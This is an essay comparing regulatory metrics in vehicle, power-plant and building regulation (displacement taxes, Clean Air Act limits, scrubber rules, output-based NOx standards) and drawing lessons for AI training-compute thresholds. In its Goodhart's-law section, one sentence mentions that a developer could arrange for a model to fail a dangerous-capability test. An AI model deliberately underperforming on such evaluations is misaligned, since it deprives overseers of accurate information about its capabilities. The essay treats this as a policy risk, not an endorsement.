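# Input Metrics and Performance-Adjusted Metrics in Vehicle and Emissions Regulation, and Their Lessons for AI Compute Triggers

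## What a regulatory metric measures

A regulatory metric is the number that determines whether a legal rule applies to a product, or how heavily. For advanced AI models, lawmakers have mostly chosen to count the floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training, which are single steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. *Beyond FLOPs* (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn) describes duties that start at 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and New York. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of fewer operations, so the ability that a fixed threshold corresponds to changes each year. One remedy would be to count "effective compute" instead, which is training FLOP multiplied by an estimate of how much more each FLOP achieves than it did with the methods of some reference date. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls effective compute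 highly promising but advises regulators against using it for now.

Governments have faced the same kind of choice in regulating cars, power stations and greenhouse gases, in some cases for about a century. They have tried metrics that were easy to measure, better metrics, and easy metrics with corrections, and manufacturers and engineers have responded to all three.

### From input to harm

A petrol car with four cylinders, each 80 millimetres across with a piston stroke of 80 millimetres, has an engine displacement of π/4 × 8² × 8 × 4, or about 1,600 cubic centimetres. Anyone with the engine drawings can calculate this. Cylinder size limits how much air and fuel the engine takes in at each stroke, and so partly determines its power. Power in turn affects how much fuel the car burns, though weight, shape, gearing and driving style matter too. If the car burns 6 litres per 100 kilometres,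 and a litre of petrol yields roughly 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, it emits about 138 grams per kilometre. This gas accumulates in the atmosphere and warms it, by an amount that depends on how far people drive.

A rule can attach at any point on this chain from input through performance to harm. An *input metric* measures what goes into a product or process, such as cylinder size, litres of fuel or training FLOP. A *performance metric* measures what the product does, including results its owner wants, such as power, and results the owner may not want, such as grams of CO2 per kilometre. Measures of an AI model's capabilities are also performance metrics. A metric's name can be misleading. Britain once taxed cars on a "horsepower" figure that was actually an input metric, because it was calculated from the bore and number of the cylinders.

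An *adjusted metric* multiplies a countable quantity by a factor meant to make it track performance or harm more closely. A factor that turns one quantity into another for legal purposes is a *conversion factor*. The 2.3 kilograms per litre is an easy case because chemistry fixes it. The factor that turns tonnes of methane into tonnes of CO2-equivalent is harder, because someone has to choose the number of years over which to compare the two gases. Effective compute depends on an estimate of technical progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) repeats an illustration from the AI company Anthropic in which three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency make a ninefold "effective scaleup". The hard part is estimating the efficiency gain. Heim and Koessler argue more generally that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the performance measure it is tied to.

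FLOP measure the total computation performed, as an odometer measures total distance. Chip makers advertise FLOP per *second*, which is a speed. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, a thousand A100s would take about a year to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. In practice they would take longer, because chips rarely run at their rated speed.

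Heim and Koessler describe the AI version of the chain with an extra link. More training compute tends to go with lower loss (roughly, the error a model makes in predicting data), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of the three correlations is perfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". The link between capability and risk is probably the weakest. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) gives the case of the Dutch tax agency, which used a simple profiling algorithm to look for benefit fraud. The algorithm needed only modest computing power, so counting FLOP would not have identified it as a risk. It wrongly flagged low-income families and people with dual nationality, and unjust debt collection, family separations and suicides followed.

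She also compares judging an AI model by its FLOP to judging a car by its horsepower. Cylinder size is a closer comparison, because FLOP measure the computation a developer uses, while horsepower measures what an engine delivers. The distinction matters because input and output metrics fail in different ways.

Harm itself is hard to regulate, mostly because it arrives too late to act on and because nobody can trace a fraction of a degree of warming to one car. Quantities earlier in the causal chain are easier to measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and communicate, and more predictable for the companies they apply to. In Heim and Koessler's first-pass ranking of possible AI metrics, harm and risk estimates score high on correlation with risk and low on ease of measurement, while training compute scores medium on the first and high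 on the second. This pattern is to be expected, though the scores are Heim and Koessler's judgements rather than measurements.

### Triggers and notches

A *threshold* is any value of a metric at which the law starts to treat a product differently. Some thresholds are limits, such as the number of grams a car may emit before the manufacturer is barred from selling it. A *trigger* is a threshold that imposes duties when crossed, such as reporting or testing, but does not itself forbid anything. The compute thresholds in AI law are triggers, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the legal research institute LawAI, recommends treating them as a filter that leads to closer scrutiny.

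A trigger can rely on a less accurate metric than a limit can. If a trigger catches a harmless model, the developer has to file some reports and run some tests, whereas a limit that catches a harmless product keeps it off the market. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend attaching light, reversible duties to crude proxies and reserving more burdensome duties for metrics that track risk more closely. Many of the car rules set taxes or limits, so a metric that failed there might still work as a trigger.

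A *notch* is a point in a schedule where a tiny change in the metric causes a jump in tax or duty. For example, the trade magazine R&D World notes that the difference between 22.4 and 22.5 miles per gallon can move a car into another tax class. A smooth schedule, such as a fixed charge per gram of CO2, has no notches. A trigger nearly always creates one because its duties start all at once. Legislators can soften the notch, as the EU's AI Act does. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain that a developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that it poses no systemic risk, and that the European Commission may apply the duties to a model below the threshold.

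### Gaming and drift

One way a metric can go wrong is *gaming*, which means changing the metric's value, lawfully or not, without the change in behaviour or harm that the rule was written to obtain. *Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) presents evidence that carmakers adjusted fuel economy ratings to land just on the favourable side of the steps in the United States' Gas Guzzler Tax, which falls on cars with low fuel economy, and in the official fuel economy labels. For someone who drives 12,000 miles a year, going from 22.4 to 22.5 miles per gallon saves about 2.4 gallons a year. Even if real engineering produces that saving, the adjustment is gaming, because a legislature does not tax low fuel economy to save so little fuel.

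*Drift* is the loss of a metric's meaning through ordinary technical change, with no intent to avoid the rule. Training compute is drifting now. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At the low end, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 10²⁴ two years later. At the high end, it would take less than 3 × 10²¹, which about fifteen of the A100 chips above could supply in a week. This decline counts as drift because developers want cheaper training whether or not a law exists.

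*Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways to reach frontier capability while staying below a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and using more computation at inference, when the model answers questions. A developer might do this to save money, which adds to drift, or to stay under the threshold, which is gaming, but the reported FLOP would be the same. The regulator still needs to know which is happening, because penalties and tighter definitions can discourage gaming, while drift can be addressed only by revising or replacing the number.

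### Goodhart's law

According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, cylinder size tracks engine power until a tax on cylinder size gives manufacturers a reason to increase power without increasing cylinder size.

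*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of four ways such a regularity can fail. The ten smallest engines in a showroom will not all belong to the ten cleanest cars, because the correlation is loose (regressional). A relation that holds for ordinary engines may break down at sizes nobody has built before (extremal). Small engines go with low emissions partly because they sit in small cars, so fitting one to a heavy car reduces emissions less than the correlation suggests (causal). A designer may also set out to get more power from the cylinders that the tax counts (adversarial), which is the only one of the four that is gaming. Drift hardly belongs under Goodhart's law, since it can occur without pressure from a regulator.

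Goodhart's law applies to performance metrics as well as crude input metrics. A laboratory reading of CO2 becomes a target once a tax depends on it, and so does a score on a test of dangerous capabilities, which a developer could arrange for its model to fail. How far a metric can diverge from the goal matters more than which kind of metric it is. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves a version of this. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. Which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large mismatches between measure and goal occur. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the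 mismatch is independent of the goal, and finds that where very large values of both are rare, the dependence does not change the nature of the effect.

These theorems concern idealised optimisation and apply only loosely to carmakers, but they suggest why a metric's position on the chain does not determine its quality. A performance metric may track the harm more closely on average yet be enormously wrong about a few products, while a cruder input metric may be modestly wrong about almost all of them.

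### Five questions for every metric

Asking the same five questions about each case makes the cases easier to compare. The questions overlap with the features Heim and Koessler use to rate AI metrics.

1. Can anyone know the number before the product exists? Engine drawings give cylinder size, but a laboratory needs a finished car to measure its exhaust. AI developers can estimate training FLOP from the planned design and the amount of data, whereas capability shows itself only during training and afterwards. This matters when a duty has to start early, such as guarding a model against theft while it is still in training.

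2. Who measures it? It may be the maker, a public laboratory, or a third party that the maker pays. Heim and Koessler count it in favour of training compute that the firms renting out the chips can check usage without seeing how the model works. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) is less sanguine, and points out that companies do not necessarily disclose, or even track, the exact compute they used. Heim and Koessler themselves concede that no standard method of counting exists.

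3. How fast does its meaning drift? A gram of CO2 is the same gram in any decade, and a cubic centimetre of cylinder is not worth the same power. A falling price is a separate matter. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling every 2.1 years in the FLOP that a dollar buys on machine-learning chips. Cheaper compute brings more developers over a fixed line, but it leaves unchanged what the count says about any one model.

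4. What does it cost to game? Gaming is cheap when the maker can move the number and keep whatever its customers pay for. Heim and Koessler rate training compute as hard to circumvent because, with the methods held fixed, less compute means a less capable model. The condition does a lot of work there. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another and gets powerful capabilities for a fraction of the FLOP, and that makes the rating look generous.

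5. Who may change it? Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, in the text at ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. California went the other way. An analysis from the California State Assembly records amendments that struck out the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, and substituted an annual report from the state's Department of Technology with recommendations to the Legislature. LawAI, commenting on a draft report on California's AI policy, argued that any threshold will become obsolete and that quick, regular updating should therefore be a core part of the design. The argument is persuasive where drift is fast. It has a price, though: companies plan products years ahead around the number, and whoever has the power to move it will hear from them.

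## Design standards and performance standards in environmental law

A *design standard* specifies what a firm must install or how it must work, such as by requiring a filter of a stated type on every new boiler. A *performance standard* sets a result, such as a limit on the grams of soot a boiler may emit per hour, and lets the firm choose the method. An inspector can check the filter by looking at the boiler but needs an instrument to check the soot. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, therefore counts a means of verifying the result as part of the performance standard.

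### Limits derived from a technology

Many pollution limits combine design and performance standards. For example, section 111 of the US Clean Air Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Standards of performance for new stationary sources*, covers new industrial sources of air pollution. Under it, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) identifies the "best system of emission reduction" among those adequately demonstrated, weighing cost, energy use and side effects. The agency then sets a limit based on what this system can achieve, but with narrow exceptions it may not require anyone to install the system. Suppose the system is a filter that captures 90 per cent of a pollutant, and a plant without one emits 10 kilograms an hour. The limit would be 1 kilogram an hour, and the plant could meet it by installing the filter or changing its fuel.

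Limits of this sort are *technology-based*. They depend on what engineers can do rather than on how much pollution people can safely breathe, so they become outdated as technology improves. The scrubbers that utilities installed in the 1970s and 1980s typically removed 80 to 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide from chimney gases, according to NESCAUM (2011), an association of air agencies in the north-eastern states. A limit based on those scrubbers is too lax once better ones exist. Section 111 therefore requires EPA to review its limits at least every eight years, unless the agency finds a review unnecessary, and to consider the reductions that plants achieve in practice. A state governor can also force a revision by showing that a better technology has been adequately demonstrated.

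The word "system" can be read broadly. In the Clean Power Plan, a now defunct federal rule on power stations, EPA counted replacing coal-fired electricity with gas-fired electricity as part of the best system, as *The Clean Power Plan Autopsy* describes.

### The case for performance standards

The economic argument for performance standards is that plant operators know their costs better than an agency does and want to spend as little as possible, so if the law lets them choose, they will use the cheapest method that meets the limit. Suppose a filter would cost one plant $1 million and a second plant, which has no room for it, $5 million, but the second plant could meet the same limit by switching fuels for $2 million. Requiring filters would cost the two plants $6 million in total, while setting only the limit would cost them $3 million for the same emissions.

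The third premise is that performance standards encourage innovation, because a cheaper method discovered later would also comply. Under a design standard, a firm that invents something better must still install the prescribed technology. This premise is less secure than the other two. May's survey of the literature treats the expected gains as hypotheses, and finds that the incentive to innovate depends on industry structure and on what innovation costs compared with current methods. It also finds little incentive to do better than the minimum. A firm that experiments under a strict limit risks missing it. Congress seems to have had doubts as well, because section 111 offers temporary waivers to plants that try a promising but unproven technology.

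All of this assumes that the regulator can find out, at a tolerable cost, whether the plant met the limit. If it cannot, the plant's cheapest option is to appear compliant, and the freedom that was meant to make reductions cheaper lets it avoid making them. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which May cites, warned that accurate monitoring technology can be costly to develop, sometimes prohibitively so.

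Section 111(h) of the Clean Air Act in effect writes this assumption into statute. It lets EPA prescribe design, equipment, work practices or operating methods, but only where it is "not feasible to prescribe or enforce a standard of performance". Congress defined that phrase narrowly, to cover two cases. The first is a pollutant that cannot be emitted through a "conveyance" built to emit or capture it, or for which using such a conveyance would conflict with other laws. Dust blowing off an open coal pile is an obvious candidate, since there is no pipe in which to place an instrument. The second is a class of sources whose emissions are impracticable to measure for technological or economic reasons.

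Even then, the design standard is a fallback. EPA must add requirements for operation and maintenance, because a broken filter would still meet a requirement to install one. It must accept any other method that someone proves to be at least as effective, and it must return to an emission limit as soon as one becomes feasible.

Some regulators instead require firms to plan how they will reach a public goal, but let them choose the means. Coglianese and Lazer describe such rules in *Management-Based Regulation*, with food safety as one example. The regulator can then inspect the plan, which is easier to obtain than a measured result but is weaker evidence that the firm has met the goal.

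### Sulphur from new coal plants

In 1971 EPA limited large new coal-fired power plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (MBtu) of heat in the fuel. Based on a figure in the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), a typical 500-megawatt plant burns about 5,000 MBtu of fuel an hour, so it could emit about 6,000 pounds of sulphur dioxide an hour. A utility could meet the limit by burning low-sulphur coal, without installing pollution controls.

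Congress closed this route in 1977. It required the standard to achieve, besides a limit on emissions, a percentage reduction from what the untreated fuel would have emitted. EPA's final rule of June 1979 kept the ceiling of 1.2 pounds and required plants to remove 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide. A plant that got its emissions below 0.60 pounds could remove less, but never less than 70 per cent. The rule works out as follows for coals of different sulphur content, in pounds of sulphur dioxide per MBtu:

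| Emissions if burned untreated | Removal required | Emissions after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 85% | 0.6 |
| 8 | 90% | 0.8 |
| 12 | 90% | 1.2 |

A new plant could burn the 8-pound coal with a 90 per cent scrubber and lawfully emit 0.8 pounds. A plant that burned the 0.8-pound coal with no scrubber would emit the same amount but break the law, because a percentage reduction measures what the cleaning equipment removes, and dirtier coal has more to remove.

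The 1979 rule was a performance standard in form but close to a design standard in effect. Section 111 barred EPA from requiring any particular technology, and the rule did not require one. But no party in *Costle* disputed that, with the technology of the time, the 70 per cent floor meant that every new coal plant needed a scrubber. The main type, the wet scrubber, sprays a slurry of lime or limestone into the flue gas, where it reacts with the sulphur dioxide and leaves a sludge. A newer "dry" type used much less water and was expected to be cheaper.

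The rationale for this lay in Congress's purposes for the standards. The parties agreed on six, including installing controls during construction, when they cost less than they would later, and forcing the development of better technology. Congress also wanted new plants to burn high-sulphur coal, leaving the low-sulphur coal for old plants, where controls are harder to fit. The rule could make sense for the whole fleet if the old plants did buy the cleaner coal, even though it looks perverse when judged one plant at a time. The standard for new plants did not require old plants to buy that coal.

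### The quarrel over scrubbers

Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler attacked the policy in a 1980 article and then in a book, *Clean Coal/Dirty Air*. They argued that the public would pay tens of billions of dollars for environmental goals it could reach "more cheaply, more quickly, and more surely by other means" (quoted in Brady, 1982, *Clean Coal/Dirty Air, Bruce A. Ackerman and William T. Hassler*). One such means, washing coal before burning it, removes 20 to 40 per cent of the discharge at much lower cost than full scrubbing, but it could never satisfy a 70 per cent floor.

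Ackerman and Hassler traced the result to an alliance between environmental groups and the producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states. The producers stood to gain because a utility near an eastern mine had much less reason to pay for clean western coal if every new plant needed a scrubber anyway. Ackerman and Hassler proposed that Congress set deadlines for monitored improvements in air quality and let the agency decide how to achieve them.

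The "dirty air" of the title refers to the claim that requiring scrubbers can worsen pollution, because they make new plants more expensive and so give utilities a reason to keep older, dirtier ones running. EPA's forecasts for 1995 show something like this effect. A uniform 90 per cent rule would have cost $4.4 billion a year and left national emissions at 20.7 million tons, while the sliding scale that EPA adopted would cost $3.3 billion and leave them at 20.5 million. In the East, emissions would have been 0.4 million tons higher under the uniform rule. The national difference of 200,000 tons is within the model's margin of error, according to Smith and Randle's *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* (1981), so the extra $1.1 billion a year is stronger evidence against the uniform rule.

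NYU Law's *A Law's Tragic Flaw* describes a later book by Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, who blame the Clean Air Act's lenient treatment of existing plants for keeping coal plants open decades longer than legislators expected. They criticize the exemption rather than the scrubber requirement, but a costly rule for new plants makes such an exemption worth more.

Smith and Randle, one an EPA official and the other a former one, wrote in a private capacity to defend the 1979 rule. They mainly object that Ackerman and Hassler had attacked the uniform scrubbing that EPA proposed in 1978 and then dropped. They report that the adopted rule would cut forecast 1995 emissions by 3.4 million tons, or 14 per cent, compared with the 1971 limit, with reductions in every region. The correction is fair, but the forecast depends on dry scrubbers being cheap. Smith and Randle concede in a footnote that with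 wet-scrubber costs the model forecasts a slight increase in the Midwest, and when they wrote, utilities were still building their first three full-scale plants with dry scrubbers.

They also dispute that washing was a bargain. They put its cost at $200 to $2,800 per ton of sulphur dioxide removed, compared with roughly $330 to $1,030 for scrubbing at plants burning typical midwestern and Appalachian coal. For coal as clean as the 0.8-pound example, however, they put the cost of scrubbing at $2,000 a ton with a wet scrubber and about $1,500 with a dry one. The rule cost the most per ton where the coal was already cleanest, which was much of the critics' complaint.

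Smith and Randle are more persuasive about cheating. Low-sulphur coal typically cost 20 per cent more than high-sulphur coal, so a utility that complied by burning low-sulphur coal could save money every day by secretly burning higher-sulphur coal instead. A utility with a scrubber has already committed to most of the expense, so it saves less by switching the scrubber off. Smith and Randle also prefer chimney monitors, which complete a reading every fifteen minutes, to coal samples, which gave averages over periods from a day to ninety days. But a plant burning low-sulphur coal could also have a monitor in its chimney, so this second point supports monitors more than scrubbers.

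The court upheld the rule in 1981, but it considered only whether EPA had acted within its powers and given adequate reasons. No party argued that plants should be allowed to comply just by burning untreated low-sulphur coal, so the judges did not decide whether the Act permitted that. Congress later removed the percentage requirement from the definition of the standard.

### Leaking buildings in New Zealand

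Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, finds little empirical research on the strengths and weaknesses of performance standards, the approach that the scrubber dispute might seem to favor. The reasons people give for using them "remain largely theoretical and conjectural". The claim that they yield more innovation than design standards is therefore less well established than its popularity suggests. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2015) had already examined the approach's limits after the carmaker's diesel emissions scandal. Coglianese wants regulators to look closely at how they would enforce each alternative before they choose, not to give up performance standards.

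New Zealand adopted a performance-based building code but did not check compliance closely enough. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the code replaced prescriptive rules on 1 January 1993 to encourage innovation and efficiency in the industry. May writes that builders could use any method that met the code's objectives, that a private certifier could approve a building in place of the local authority, which had to accept the certificate, and that the Act did not specify any inspections during construction.

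Builders did innovate, and one of the official inquiries concluded that the Act had clearly given them scope to develop new and cheaper solutions. These included houses and apartment blocks clad in flat panels or synthetic stucco, many of which turned out to leak from the mid-1990s. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the liability. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* gives that as the lowest of several estimates. The highest is NZ$33 billion, based on 110,000 dwellings at an average of NZ$300,000 each.

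The main failure was in measurement. Nobody can observe a wall's resistance to decades of rain on the day the building is finished, so the certifiers were approving predictions. The inquiries found that the code had too little detail on keeping out moisture, that there were no approved methods for weathertightness, and that neither local authorities nor private certifiers could judge the new cladding systems. Developers could also choose where to build and who would certify the work, which rewarded lenient certifiers and produced what May calls a race to the bottom. *Weathertight Buildings and Performance Based Regulation* adds that feedback from the local authorities was weak.

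An article in the trade magazine Building Today defends the code by arguing that no leaky building complied with it. This may well be true, but a standard isn't working if thousands of buildings can fail it unnoticed. Both inquiries nevertheless supported keeping the performance-based approach, and the 2004 replacement regime did so in a form that *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes as more conservative.

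## Power plant limits per unit of fuel and per unit of electricity

An emission limit for a power plant is usually a ratio, and limits on the same pollutant can have different denominators. An *input-based* limit, like the 1971 ceiling on sulphur dioxide, divides emissions by the fuel burned, in pounds per million British thermal units (MBtu). An *output-based* limit divides emissions by the useful product, which for a power plant is electricity, in pounds per megawatt-hour (MWh). An input-based limit is still a performance standard, because it limits what the plant emits and uses an input only as the denominator.

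The two are linked by the plant's *heat rate*, the amount of fuel heat it needs to generate a unit of electricity. Engineers usually quote this in Btu per kilowatt-hour, and 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour is the same as 10 MBtu per MWh. A lower heat rate means a more efficient plant. Suppose two plants both emit 0.15 pounds of nitrogen oxides (NOx, which contribute to smog and acid rain) per MBtu:

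| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Heat rate (MBtu per MWh) | 10 | 7 |
| Share of fuel heat turned into electricity | 34% | 49% |
| NOx per MBtu of fuel | 0.15 lb | 0.15 lb |
| NOx per MWh of electricity | 1.50 lb | 1.05 lb |

Both plants just meet an input-based limit of 0.15 pounds of NOx per MBtu, although A emits 43 per cent more NOx than B for the same electricity. Under an output-based limit of 1.2 pounds per MWh, B would comply and A would not. To comply, A's owner could either clean the exhaust to 0.12 pounds per MBtu or improve the heat rate from 10 to 8 MBtu per MWh. Improving the heat rate would not help A comply with a limit per MBtu.

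Early Clean Air Act rules limited emissions per unit of fuel partly because regulators had better data on fuel, according to EPA's *Output-Based Regulations* (2014), a handbook for state and local officials. Compliance tests then reinforced this choice by recording heat input and generally ignoring output. Other industries already had output-based limits, such as pounds of pollutant per ton of glass, and car standards used grams per mile.

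### The 1998 standard for nitrogen oxides

In 1997, EPA proposed an output-based NOx limit for new utility boilers. The final rule, *Revision of Standards of Performance for Nitrogen Oxide Emissions* (1998), set the limit at 1.6 pounds per MWh, regardless of fuel. Old boilers that became subject to the standard through modification or reconstruction kept a limit of 0.15 pounds per MBtu.

EPA derived the limit per unit of electricity from a limit per unit of fuel. It judged that boilers with the best demonstrated controls could achieve 0.15 pounds per MBtu, then used an assumed heat rate to convert this into pounds per MWh. The proposal assumed 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, which gives 1.35 pounds per MWh. Most commenters on this assumption opposed it, and several cited units running at 10,000 to 11,000 Btu. EPA collected data from four modern boilers and settled on 1.6 pounds, equivalent to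 a heat rate of about 10,700 Btu. The revision loosened the limit by about 19 per cent, although EPA still assumed the pollution controls would perform equally well.

An efficient new boiler could use this slack. At 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, it could comply while emitting 0.178 pounds per MBtu, which is more than a modified old boiler could emit. The Stanton plant, one of the four that EPA examined, emitted 0.17 pounds per MBtu, but at its heat rate of 10,250 that came to 1.74 pounds per MWh. A new plant with those figures would have had to improve its controls or its efficiency to comply.

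Industry objected that competition already rewarded efficiency, that the new format would complicate monitoring, and that it would penalise plants burning low-grade fuel such as waste coal. EPA answered the last objection convincingly by pointing to the Northampton plant, which burned only waste coal and emitted less than 0.8 pounds per MWh. Industry also complained that the rules would be inconsistent, and this objection was stronger. Federal acid-rain limits, in the text reproduced by J. J. Keller, are in pounds per MBtu averaged over a year, so a utility could have to report the same pollutant in two units.

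Several states also adopted output-based limits, especially for small generators. EPA's handbook lists California, Texas, Delaware and Connecticut among them, and New Jersey limited mercury in milligrams per MWh. EPA also proposed an output-based limit for sulphur dioxide to replace the percentage-reduction requirement at issue in the scrubber dispute.

### Sharing out allowances

The same choice arises in a cap-and-trade programme, where the government fixes total emissions and plants must hold an *allowance* for each ton they emit. Suppose plants A and B each generate a million MWh a year, and the government has 1,700 allowances to give them. If it allocates them by fuel burned, A, the less efficient plant, gets 1,000 and B gets 700. If it allocates them by electricity generated, each gets 850.

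The cap limits total emissions whether allowances are allocated by fuel or by electricity, so a one-time allocation based on past years mainly determines who receives the valuable allowances. If the government recalculates the shares periodically, a plant can earn more allowances by burning more fuel under an input basis, or by generating more electricity under an output basis. An output basis can also include wind farms, which burn no fuel. The acid rain programme created in 1990 allocated allowances by historical heat input. EPA issued guidance on output-based allocation for NOx trading in 2000, and the handbook lists Massachusetts, New Jersey and Ohio among the states that used it.

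### Gross or net electricity

A plant uses some of its own electricity to run fans, pumps and pollution controls. *Gross* output is everything the generator produces, and *net* output is what remains for customers. If a plant generates 500 megawatts, uses 40 itself and emits 800 pounds of NOx an hour, it emits 1.60 pounds per gross MWh and 1.74 per net MWh. It would just meet the 1998 limit if measured by gross output but exceed it if measured by net output.

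EPA's 1997 proposal used net output, which is closer to what the public gets from the plant. Commenters objected that it was hard to measure because hundreds of motors and other equipment drew power around each plant. EPA switched to gross output, reasoning that one meter on the outgoing line could not separate a regulated boiler's electricity from that of an unregulated boiler on the same site. As a result, a utility gets no credit for installing more efficient fans.

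Gross output can still reflect some of the energy that pollution controls consume. EPA's *BSER At-A-Glance* (2024), a summary of later carbon dioxide standards, equates capturing 90 per cent of a coal plant's CO2 with an 88.4 per cent cut in pounds emitted per gross MWh. The two figures imply that the plant generates about 14 per cent less electricity from the same fuel, presumably because the capture equipment takes steam that would otherwise drive the turbine.

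### The credit for useful heat

A *combined heat and power* (CHP) plant sells steam or hot water as well as electricity. Dividing its emissions by electricity alone would ignore the heat, so the regulator has to choose a conversion factor, which sets how many MWh of electricity a given amount of heat counts as.

Take a CHP plant that burns 100 MBtu of fuel, turns 30 into electricity and 45 into useful steam, and emits 15 pounds of NOx. It generates 8.8 MWh of electricity, and the steam contains another 13.2 MWh of heat. The result under the 1998 limit depends heavily on the credit:

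| Credit for the steam | Counted output (MWh) | NOx per counted MWh | NOx allowed per MBtu of fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 1.71 lb | 0.14 lb |
| 38% | 13.8 | 1.09 lb | 0.22 lb |
| 50% | 15.4 | 0.97 lb | 0.25 lb |
| 75% | 18.7 | 0.80 lb | 0.30 lb |
| 100% | 22.0 | 0.68 lb | 0.35 lb |

The plant fails with no credit and passes easily with full credit. EPA considered a 38 per cent credit, roughly the largest share of the steam's energy that a plant could have turned into electricity, but rejected it because it wanted to encourage CHP. It also rejected credits above 50 per cent because it thought they could produce "an artificially high output rate", particularly at plants that export much of their steam. With full credit, as the last column shows, the plant could emit more than twice the 0.15 pounds per MBtu from which EPA had derived the limit.

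EPA settled on a credit of 50 per cent. Commenters complained that this figure came from a federal energy law that used it for another purpose, to define which plants qualified for certain treatment. EPA defended it as simple to monitor and favourable to CHP, and asked for further suggestions. The 2014 handbook gives a figure of 75 per cent for the credit under the same standard. For the plant in the table, raising the credit from 50 to 75 per cent lowers the official emission rate by 18 per cent without changing actual emissions.

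EPA's *Accounting for CHP in Output-Based Regulations* (2013) calls this the equivalence approach and sets out an alternative based on avoided emissions. The regulator estimates what a separate boiler would have emitted in making the steam and subtracts that from the CHP plant's emissions. If that boiler were 80 per cent efficient and emitted 0.20 pounds per MBtu, the 1998 limit for most industrial boilers, it would have emitted about 11 pounds, and the CHP plant's rate would fall to 0.43 pounds per MWh. With a gas boiler emitting 0.10 pounds per MBtu, the rate would be 1.07. This comparison is more relevant, but the result depends on which hypothetical boiler the regulator assumes.

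### Averaging time and part-load running

Plants use more fuel per MWh when they run well below capacity. The Birchwood plant in Virginia, another of the four in EPA's sample, reported a heat rate of 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour at full load and about 10,700 at 32 per cent load, with full credit for its steam. At a constant 0.15 pounds of NOx per MBtu, those heat rates give 1.35 and 1.61 pounds per MWh. The plant would therefore breach an hourly limit of 1.6 pounds per MWh whenever demand was low, even with its pollution controls working normally.

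The 1998 rule instead used a rolling 30-day average. If Birchwood spent equal hours at the two loads, its total emissions divided by its total output would be about 1.41 pounds per MWh. Averaging accommodates plants that adjust their output to demand, which the grid needs. But a longer averaging period also lets a plant offset days above the limit with days below it.

Regulators can also set different standards depending on how much a plant runs. E&E News' *EPA's power plant repeal could leave some rules in place* describes how EPA's 2024 rule did this for CO2 from new gas turbines. Turbines running below 20 per cent of capacity had to burn cleaner fuels, those between 20 and 40 per cent had to meet an efficiency-based limit, and those above 40 per cent had to meet a tighter limit, followed by carbon capture from 2032. The 40 per cent line was a notch, because an owner just above it could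 avoid the capture requirement by running the plant slightly less.

### Carbon dioxide limits in late 2026

The choice of denominator matters more for CO2 than for NOx. Burning natural gas releases about 117 pounds of CO2 per MBtu regardless of the plant's efficiency, so without carbon capture an input-based limit could only distinguish between fuels. A gas plant with a heat rate of 7 MBtu per MWh emits about 820 pounds of CO2 per MWh, while one with a heat rate of 10 emits 1,170. For a given fuel, a CO2 limit per MWh effectively limits the heat rate.

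A 2019 federal rule for existing coal plants relied on improvements in heat rate, a measure of efficiency (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2024). EPA replaced it in 2024 with stricter standards, many of them based on carbon capture, but kept efficiency as the basis for the first phase of limits on new gas turbines.

In June 2025, EPA's *Repeal of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Standards for Fossil Fuel-Fired Electric Generating Units* (2025) proposed to repeal all federal greenhouse gas standards for these plants, with a narrower repeal as an alternative. EPA finalised the narrower repeal on 14 September 2026. *Environmental Protection Agency*, a report to Congress from GAO, the federal audit office, gives the repeal's effective date as 16 November 2026.

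According to EPA (2026), the final rule repeals the guidelines for existing coal, oil and gas steam plants, as well as the standards based on carbon capture for coal plants undergoing large modifications and for new gas turbines that run most of the time. It keeps the efficiency-based limits for turbines and the 2015 standards for new steam plants, which assume partial carbon capture. EPA's reasons include that 90 per cent capture is too costly and not adequately demonstrated, according to National Law Review's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Carbon Pollution Standards* (2026).

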